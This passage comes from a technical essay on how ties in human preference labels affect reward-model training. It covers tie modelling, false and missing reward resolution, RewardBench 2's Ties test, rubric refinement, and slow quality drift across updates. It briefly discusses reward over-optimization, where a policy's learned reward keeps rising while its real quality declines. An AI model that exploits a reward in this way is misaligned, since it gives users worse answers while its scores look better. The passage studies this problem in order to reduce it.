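If careful judges are going to examine near-ties anyway, they could pick the slightly better response, and the developer could train on their choices. These labels would carry some information about quality, just as Peirce and Jastrow's zero-confidence judgments were informative. Assigning labels at random would lose that information.

The main argument against this is that irrelevant features are most likely to influence a judgment when the real difference is tiny. If judges had to choose on the ties in the second row of the table, where quality is equal, and picked the longer response 60% of the time, the weight on length would rise to 0.146. That is more than double its value without the extra pairs and higher than the weight on quality. In this example, slight preferences do more harm than good once judges pick the longer response more than about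 54% of the time. Balanced labels keep that share at exactly 50% whatever the judges' biases, and they do the same for features the developer has never thought to measure.

The benefit of slight preferences also disappears as the responses become equally good, because a pair with almost no difference in quality barely changes the weight for quality. These are also the pairs that judges would have to work hardest to compare.

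Developers can also collect decisive pairs in which the better response is shorter. Each such pair lowers the weight on length more reliably than a tie does, but the developer has to know that length is the problem. These pairs also keep lowering the weight after it reaches zero, so too many of them would teach the model to prefer short responses for their own sake.

If developers asked annotators which response they lean towards after each tie, they could compare these approaches on the same pairs. If annotators lean towards longer or more flattering responses, careful judges can check whether those responses are better. If they aren't, the developer can discard the leanings and enter each tied pair twice, once with each response as the preferred one.

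## Reward resolution among the best responses

Reward resolution is the smallest true difference in quality that a learned reward orders reliably. A reward has false resolution when it scores equally good responses far apart, and missing resolution when it gives nearly the same score to responses that differ in quality. Both errors matter most among the best responses, because training moves the policy towards those responses.

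### Why errors at the top cost most

The cost of an error depends on where in the range it occurs, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues showed in *Chasing the Tail* (2025). They place the reference model's responses to a prompt on a scale from 0 to 1 by true quality, so that a response at 0.9 is better than 90% of the others. The learned reward uses the same scale but may put the responses in the wrong order. Let q(u) be the true position of the response whose learned reward is u. The best policy weights each response by exp(u/β), so its win rate against the reference model is

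∫ q(u) exp(u/β) du / ∫ exp(u/β) du

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. At β = 0.1, the top tenth of responses by learned reward gets 63% of the policy's probability, and the bottom half gets less than 1%.

The formula gives the following win rates when the learned reward is entirely correct, and when it exactly reverses the order of the worst or the best half:

| β | Correct order | Worst half reversed | Best half reversed |
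|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66% | 63% | 60% |
| 0.2 | 81% | 79% | 63% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| 0.02 | 98% | 98% | 52% |

Without any training, the win rate would be 50%. As β falls and the policy moves further from the reference model, mistakes about poor responses stop mattering. Mistakes about good responses do little damage at first, but later cause the win rate to peak and fall. Zhang and colleagues consider these mistakes the main cause of reward over-optimization, in which a policy's reward keeps rising while its real quality declines. They also find that a reward can come close to the ideal win rate by ordering only the best 10% of responses correctly, once the policy has moved a moderate distance.

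Errors among tied responses usually do much less harm than reversing the order of half the responses. Suppose annotators cannot tell the best tenth of responses apart. A strongly optimized policy always gives the response with the highest learned reward. Its win rate approaches 100% if the reward ranks that tenth correctly, averages 95% if the order is random, and falls to 90% if it is reversed. A mistake confined to the tied group therefore lowers the win rate by at most ten percentage points. The larger danger is that training also produces new responses, and the feature that caused the mistake may raise the reward of responses outside the group.

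### Do strong responses tie more often?

If models improve while annotators' thresholds stay the same, ties might become more common. Arena's votes weakly support this. In the totals that Chen and colleagues report for pairs of unchanged models, ties made up about 16% of votes in 2023 and 19.3% between January and August 2024. The average rating of the models in Arena's comparisons rose by 245 points between May 2023 and August 2024. But the tie rate for any given pair of models did not change, so the increase must come from changes in which pairs voters compared. Better models may tie more often, or Arena may have started to pair models with closer ratings. Comparing tie rates at the same rating gap but different average ratings, as Glickman did for chess, would help separate these explanations.

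There is better evidence that strong models' responses differ less in quality, which leaves a reward model fewer differences to detect. For *RewardBench 2* (2025), Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues tested 113 reward models by having each pick the best of 16 responses to prompts from seven standard tests. They first tried generating the responses with several capable models, including Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Too many of the 16 responses were correct, so the choice among them revealed little about the reward model, and the team switched to a weaker source. A developer training a strong model can't make that switch and has to find the differences that remain.

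### False resolution

The translation experiment by Chen and colleagues directly measures false resolution. After DPO on clear pairs alone, with β at 0.1, the margins on held-out tied pairs had a standard deviation of 13.2 but averaged only 0.7 in favour of the translation with the slightly higher BLEURT score.

If the margins follow a bell curve, about 82% of them are more than 3 away from zero, where the Bradley-Terry model gives the translation with the larger reward at least a 95% chance of winning. Chen and colleagues' plot of the predicted probabilities confirms that most were near 0 or 1. Yet under the same assumption, the translation with the larger reward would have the higher BLEURT score in only about 52% of pairs, which is close to chance.

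With ties modelled by Rao-Kupper, the margins averaged 0.0, with a standard deviation of 1.3. By the same calculation, only about 2% are more than 3 away from zero. But when β is 0.1, even a margin of 1.3 means that training has changed the odds between two equally good translations by a factor of e¹³, or about 440,000. For the model trained on clear pairs alone, a typical factor is e¹³². Modelling ties removes most of the false resolution from the reward, but the rest can still affect the policy greatly.

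Raising β helps the policy more than the margins alone would indicate. At β = 1, the margins of the model trained on clear pairs still have a standard deviation of 7.9 on ties, but a margin of 7.9 now changes the odds by a factor of only about 2,700. A higher β also makes the policy learn less from real differences.

Annotation guidelines can build false resolution into the labels. The HelpSteer3 form has no tie option, and Wang and colleagues tell annotators who consider two responses tied to "slightly prefer the shorter one". This rule may be a useful correction if annotators otherwise favour long responses. But unlike a coin flip, it creates a consistent pattern that a reward model can learn, and the labels don't distinguish slightly better responses from merely shorter ones. Labelling such pairs as ties and applying the preference for brevity later would have kept the two cases separate.

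Rewards also seem to match people's judgments less well on close pairs in open-ended tasks. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) compared models' ratings with those of many annotators and found a weaker correlation on responses that people considered similar in quality. The paper suggests that models usually train on responses with clearer differences. Some of the decline is probably unavoidable, because the noise in people's average ratings is larger relative to the differences between such responses.

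### A test with many right answers

*RewardBench 2* includes a test called Ties that checks for false resolution. The test has 102 prompts, each with several equally good answers. For example, "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven right answers and any number of wrong ones. The authors wrote the prompts by hand with some help from AI models.

The score combines two requirements. Every right answer should have a higher reward than every wrong one, and the gap between the lowest right answer and the highest wrong one should be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest right answers. If a reward model gives the right answers "red" and "green" 3.0 and 2.0, and the wrong answer "pink" 1.9, it meets the first requirement but not the second, because the right answers are 1.0 apart and "green" is only 0.1 ahead of "pink". Malik and colleagues explain that the second requirement keeps the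 incentive to be correct stronger than the incentive to give less varied correct answers.

That incentive can be very strong. Suppose the reference model names each of the seven colours equally often, and the reward for "red" is 0.5 higher than for the others. With β at 0.1, the best policy answers "red" 96% of the time. Its answers are all still correct, but they have lost nearly all their variety for no reason.

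A few results from mid-2025 show that Ties measures something different from the rest of the benchmark:

| Model | Ties | Average of all six parts |
|---|---|---|
| LMUnit, Llama 3.1 70B version | 90.6 | 80.5 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 83.7 | 76.5 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3.1 8B version | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67.2 | 75.4 |

Malik and colleagues also trained Bradley-Terry reward models on pairs with a winner. The best Ties score for models built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct was 62.4 with one dataset, 56.0 with another and 87.6 with both combined. The same combination raised the score of a model built on Tulu 3 8B only to 60.6. A reward model can therefore do well on Ties without seeing any tie labels, but it is hard to predict when it will.

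Ties penalizes a judge for scoring equally good answers differently, but not for failing to separate good answers that differ in quality. A judge that gives 10 to every right answer and 1 to every wrong one would get a perfect score. Language models come close to this when they rate responses from 1 to 10. Malik and colleagues found that they often gave several candidates the same rating. Such coarse ratings are an advantage on "Name a color of the rainbow" but a serious weakness when comparing two good essays.

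It is also unclear how much a better Ties score improves a trained policy. The score correlated relatively weakly with how well reward models picked among 16 responses, and Malik and colleagues note that none of their tests of trained models covered the skill that Ties measures. Those tests mostly have one right answer, so a policy that always answered "red" would lose nothing on them. Some later work leaves Ties out. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, excludes the 102 Ties prompts because they don't fit its evaluation. Nobody appears to have reported Ties scores for reward models trained with the Rao-Kupper or Davidson loss, which would be a simple and informative experiment.

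### Missing resolution and weaker references

When nearly every comparison ends in a tie, the labels provide little information about which response is better. Take a Rao-Kupper annotator with a threshold α of 4, who ties equally good responses 96% of the time. The table gives the Fisher information about the margin from one judgment, depending on how far apart the responses are:

| Distance in thresholds | Better response wins | Tie | Information |
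|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 96% | 0.035 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 88% | 0.107 |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0.250 |
| 1.5 | 88% | 12% | 0.105 |
| 2 | 98% | 2% | 0.018 |

A judgment is most informative when the two responses are one threshold apart in quality, because a small change in quality then has the largest effect on whether the annotator reports a win or a tie. Such a judgment provides about seven times as much information as one between equally good responses. This suggests comparing each of two excellent responses with a reference that is one threshold worse, instead of with each other. As shown earlier, a consistent annotator can order tied responses only through comparisons with a reference, and for the best responses all the useful references are worse.

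With a noisy annotator, the advantage is smaller than sevenfold, because the developer has to divide the judgments between the two responses and the errors in both estimates add up. Estimating the margin between two nearly equal responses with a standard error of 0.4, a tenth of the threshold, takes about 180 judgments by direct comparison. If the threshold is known, comparing each response with a well-chosen reference takes about 100. The saving grows with the number of responses, because they can all share one reference. For four responses, comparing every pair takes about 540 judgments, while using the reference takes about 200.

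Comparing each of two responses with a weaker reference takes fewer judgments than comparing them directly only if annotators tie equally good responses more than about 93% of the time. Even for a large set of responses, the threshold is about 85%. If annotators tie equally good responses only half the time, the reference method needs about four times as many judgments as direct comparison. Developers should therefore measure the tie rate on close pairs before choosing the reference method.

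The best responses should beat a good reference about half the time and tie with it otherwise, so a developer can judge a reference by its results. The reference can be a response from an older version of the model or a good response with one point removed. It should resemble the responses it is compared with in most respects, because annotators may otherwise record ties when they cannot weigh up the differences. If thresholds grow with quality, as Weber's law could imply, the best responses will need references further below them in quality.

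### Better judges, more judgments and finer criteria

An expert who notices smaller differences may be better value for money than a reference. If an expert has half the threshold of the annotator above and the same amount of noise, a direct comparison between equally good responses carries information of 0.185 instead of 0.035. About 34 expert judgments then give the same precision as 180 direct judgments from the annotator or 100 with a reference. The expert is the cheapest option if an expert judgment costs less than about three times as much as one from the annotator.

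More judgments of the same kind help only if the annotator's impressions vary. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* gives a rule of thumb for a 90% chance of detecting a preference at the usual 5% significance level:

n ≈ 2.63/δ²

Here n is the number of decisive judgments, and δ is how far the winner's share is from one half (not the discrimination threshold). A Bradley-Terry margin of 1 gives a share of 73% and requires about 50 judgments, while a margin of 0.2 gives 55% and requires about 1,050. At a margin of 0.2, a developer who stops after 100 judgments will probably find no significant difference, but that wouldn't show that the two are equal.

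Annotators may also differ in what they mean by a tie. In a comparison of mathematical explanations, *Show Your Work in Swahili* (2026) reports that one of two annotators marked 51% of the pairs as ties and the other marked none. They gave the same label to only 41% of the pairs, but they could agree only on the 49% where the first annotator named a winner, and they picked the same winner in more than four out of five of those. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) reports a similar pattern between annotators and an AI judge, who agreed on the winner 88–93% of the time when neither recorded a tie. Disagreement about when to call a tie can thus look like disagreement about which response is better, and a separate tie threshold for each judge would remove much of this apparent disagreement.

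Annotators who judge only overall quality miss some differences between responses, however many times they repeat the judgment. A rubric divides the judgment into explicit criteria, and a response's reward is the weighted share of the criteria it meets. Rubrics can also produce ties, because two strong responses may meet all the same criteria.

Zhang and colleagues tried to fix this by using ties to find new criteria. GPT-4.1 first wrote a rubric for each prompt, then revised it to distinguish the two highest-scoring responses from a pool. Some versions repeated this with four pairs. The pool contained "good" responses from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, or a diverse set from 16 leading models. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, checked the criteria during training.

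One of their examples concerns a girl with chills, double vision and a swollen optic nerve. Two responses each diagnosed a blood clot behind the eyes, called it an emergency and scored 18 out of 20. The revised rubric added a criterion for recommending urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, which only one response did. This and a smaller new criterion about other nerves changed the scores to 25 and 22 out of 27.

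To see whether such changes improved the reward, Zhang and colleagues checked how often it agreed with GPT-4.1's choice between two responses. They took high-reward pairs from Qwen3-8B and low-reward pairs from the less capable Qwen3-8B-Base. They also trained Qwen3-8B-Base on each kind of rubric and compared its answers with those of Qwen3-8B. The last column gives its win rate on medical questions:

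| Rubric | Accuracy, high-reward pairs | Accuracy, low-reward pairs | Win rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt alone | 40.3% | 66.2% | 21.7% |
| Revised with one good pair | 42.2% | 67.9% | 22.4% |
| Revised with one great pair | 45.8% | 66.7% | 26.5% |
| Revised with four great pairs | 49.2% | 68.9% | 31.4% |
| Revised with four great and diverse pairs | 47.9% | 69.8% | 34.4% |

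A tie between two rubric scores counted as an error, so accuracies below 50% don't mean that the rubrics were worse than guessing. They may reflect ties more than wrong choices, but the study does not report the two separately. Revising the rubrics raised accuracy from the first row to the fourth by 8.9 points on high-reward pairs, where the theory predicts that accuracy matters, and by 2.7 points on low-reward pairs.

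A model told to find a difference between two responses will always find one, so this method could also create false resolution. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the results, which would hide the problem if the rubrics reflected the model's own preferences. The best evidence against this comes from HealthBench, a medical test with criteria from experts, where the policy's score rose from 0.300 with the original rubrics to 0.351 with the most revised ones. The evidence is weaker for creative work, because Zhang and colleagues excluded it from their hand-picked general prompts in favor of questions with an objectively better answer.

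An ordinary reward model did not benefit from better responses in the same way. When Zhang and colleagues trained a Bradley-Terry model on pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro, the resulting policy won 22.4% of medical comparisons, compared with 26.8% when the pairs came from the language model they were training. They suspect that the reward model learned superficial features of the stronger responses. Pairs of excellent responses seem most useful when someone identifies what makes one better.

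Human annotators often tie two responses on individual criteria but still prefer one overall. In the English data from *PRIMEAPE* (2026), they tied 52% of pairs on relevance, 47% on naturalness, 86% on truthfulness and 96% on safety, but only 14% on overall quality. A high tie rate on one criterion is therefore no reason to drop it from a rubric. The few pairs that differ on safety, for example, may be the most important ones in the dataset.

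### How small losses add up

Missing resolution is most dangerous when a developer makes many small changes and compares each new version only with the previous one. Suppose annotators have a threshold of 1, and each update makes the model 0.2 worse:

| Update | Quality | Compared with the previous version | Compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | – |
| 1 | −0.2 | Tie | Tie |
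| 3 | −0.6 | Tie | Tie |
| 5 | −1.0 | Tie | Tie |
| 6 | −1.2 | Tie | The original wins |
| 20 | −4.0 | Tie | The original wins |

Every update passes the first test, so the decline could continue forever under that test alone. Comparison with the original reveals it at the sixth update. Each update is like moving to the next cup in the coffee drinker's row.

Noise makes the loss from a single update detectable, but only with many judgments. If the threshold is four times the scale of the noise, the previous version wins about 4% of comparisons and loses 0.8%. By the rule of thumb above, the developer would need roughly 500 judgments to detect this difference reliably. After six updates, the original wins 69% of comparisons and almost never loses, so a dozen judgments are enough.

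The philosopher Warren Quinn described a similar trap in 1990, in "The Puzzle of the Self-Torturer". A person wears a device that causes pain, with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week the person may move up one setting and receive $10,000, but may never move down. Neighbouring settings feel the same, so taking the money always seems worthwhile. At the highest settings, the pain is so bad that the person would gladly give back all the money to return to 0.

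Unlike the coffee drinker, the self-torturer has cyclic preferences. He prefers each setting to the one before it, but prefers setting 0 to setting 1,000. Tversky's lexicographic semiorder produces this pattern when someone compares pain first and compares money only if the difference in pain is below a threshold. A developer who approves every update that is cheaper to run and ties on quality follows the same rule. Quinn argued that the person should choose a reasonable stopping point in advance and keep to it. A developer could similarly decide how much total quality loss from a fixed version is acceptable and reject any update that exceeds it, even one that ties with the current version.

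Annotators should compare the new version with the fixed one side by side, because comparing this year's ratings with last year's would mix changes in the model with changes in people's standards. On Arena, the share of "both are bad" votes rose for unchanged models, while the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. Chen and colleagues corrected for most of this drift by using other unchanged models as references, which reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 to 0.19 percentage points for models with enough votes.

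A fixed reference provides little information about further changes once the current model is two thresholds away from it, because nearly every comparison then has the same result. Before that happens, developers can add a newer reference and measure its distance from the old one, so that they can still calculate the total change.

### Should the reward be flat among tied responses?

A developer could give tied responses equal rewards. The main argument for doing so is that it keeps the policy from optimizing noise. If annotators cannot see a difference, a learned margin may reflect length, style or chance, and training will magnify it. Equal rewards also preserve variety. If a tie means that two responses are within one threshold of each other, the loss from choosing the worse one is at most one threshold.

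The main argument against a flat reward is that small losses add up over a very large number of uses. An annotator may not care that one explanation takes ten seconds longer to read than another, but over a million readings the difference comes to more than 2,700 hours. Peirce and Jastrow's experiment also showed that judgments that feel like guesses can help identify the better response, and a flat reward discards that evidence.

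These arguments conflict less than they seem. Suppose two tied responses differ in value by g, and a reward ranks the better one higher with probability p. Choosing the higher-ranked response then gains (2p − 1)g on average. If p is two-thirds, as it was for Peirce and Jastrow, the gain is a third of g, which justifies a small margin. If p is roughly 0.52, as it was for DPO on tied translations, the gain is about 4% of g, and a flat reward loses almost nothing. Neither case justifies a margin of 13. The strength of the evidence should determine the size of the margin, and half labels or a tie model move the margin closer to that size.

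That reasoning assumes that g is small, which a tie can't guarantee. The threshold limits only the difference in quality that annotators perceive. Suppose two styles of medical answer tie in every comparison, but one leads to a dangerous dose in one case out of 10,000. Annotators who compare a few hundred pairs will probably never see such a case, but a million uses would produce about 100. A weaker reference or a more careful tie model wouldn't reveal the problem, because it didn't affect the annotators' judgments. Finding it requires a separate check for dangerous doses. If that check finds a difference, the reward should reflect it even when every annotator has recorded a tie.
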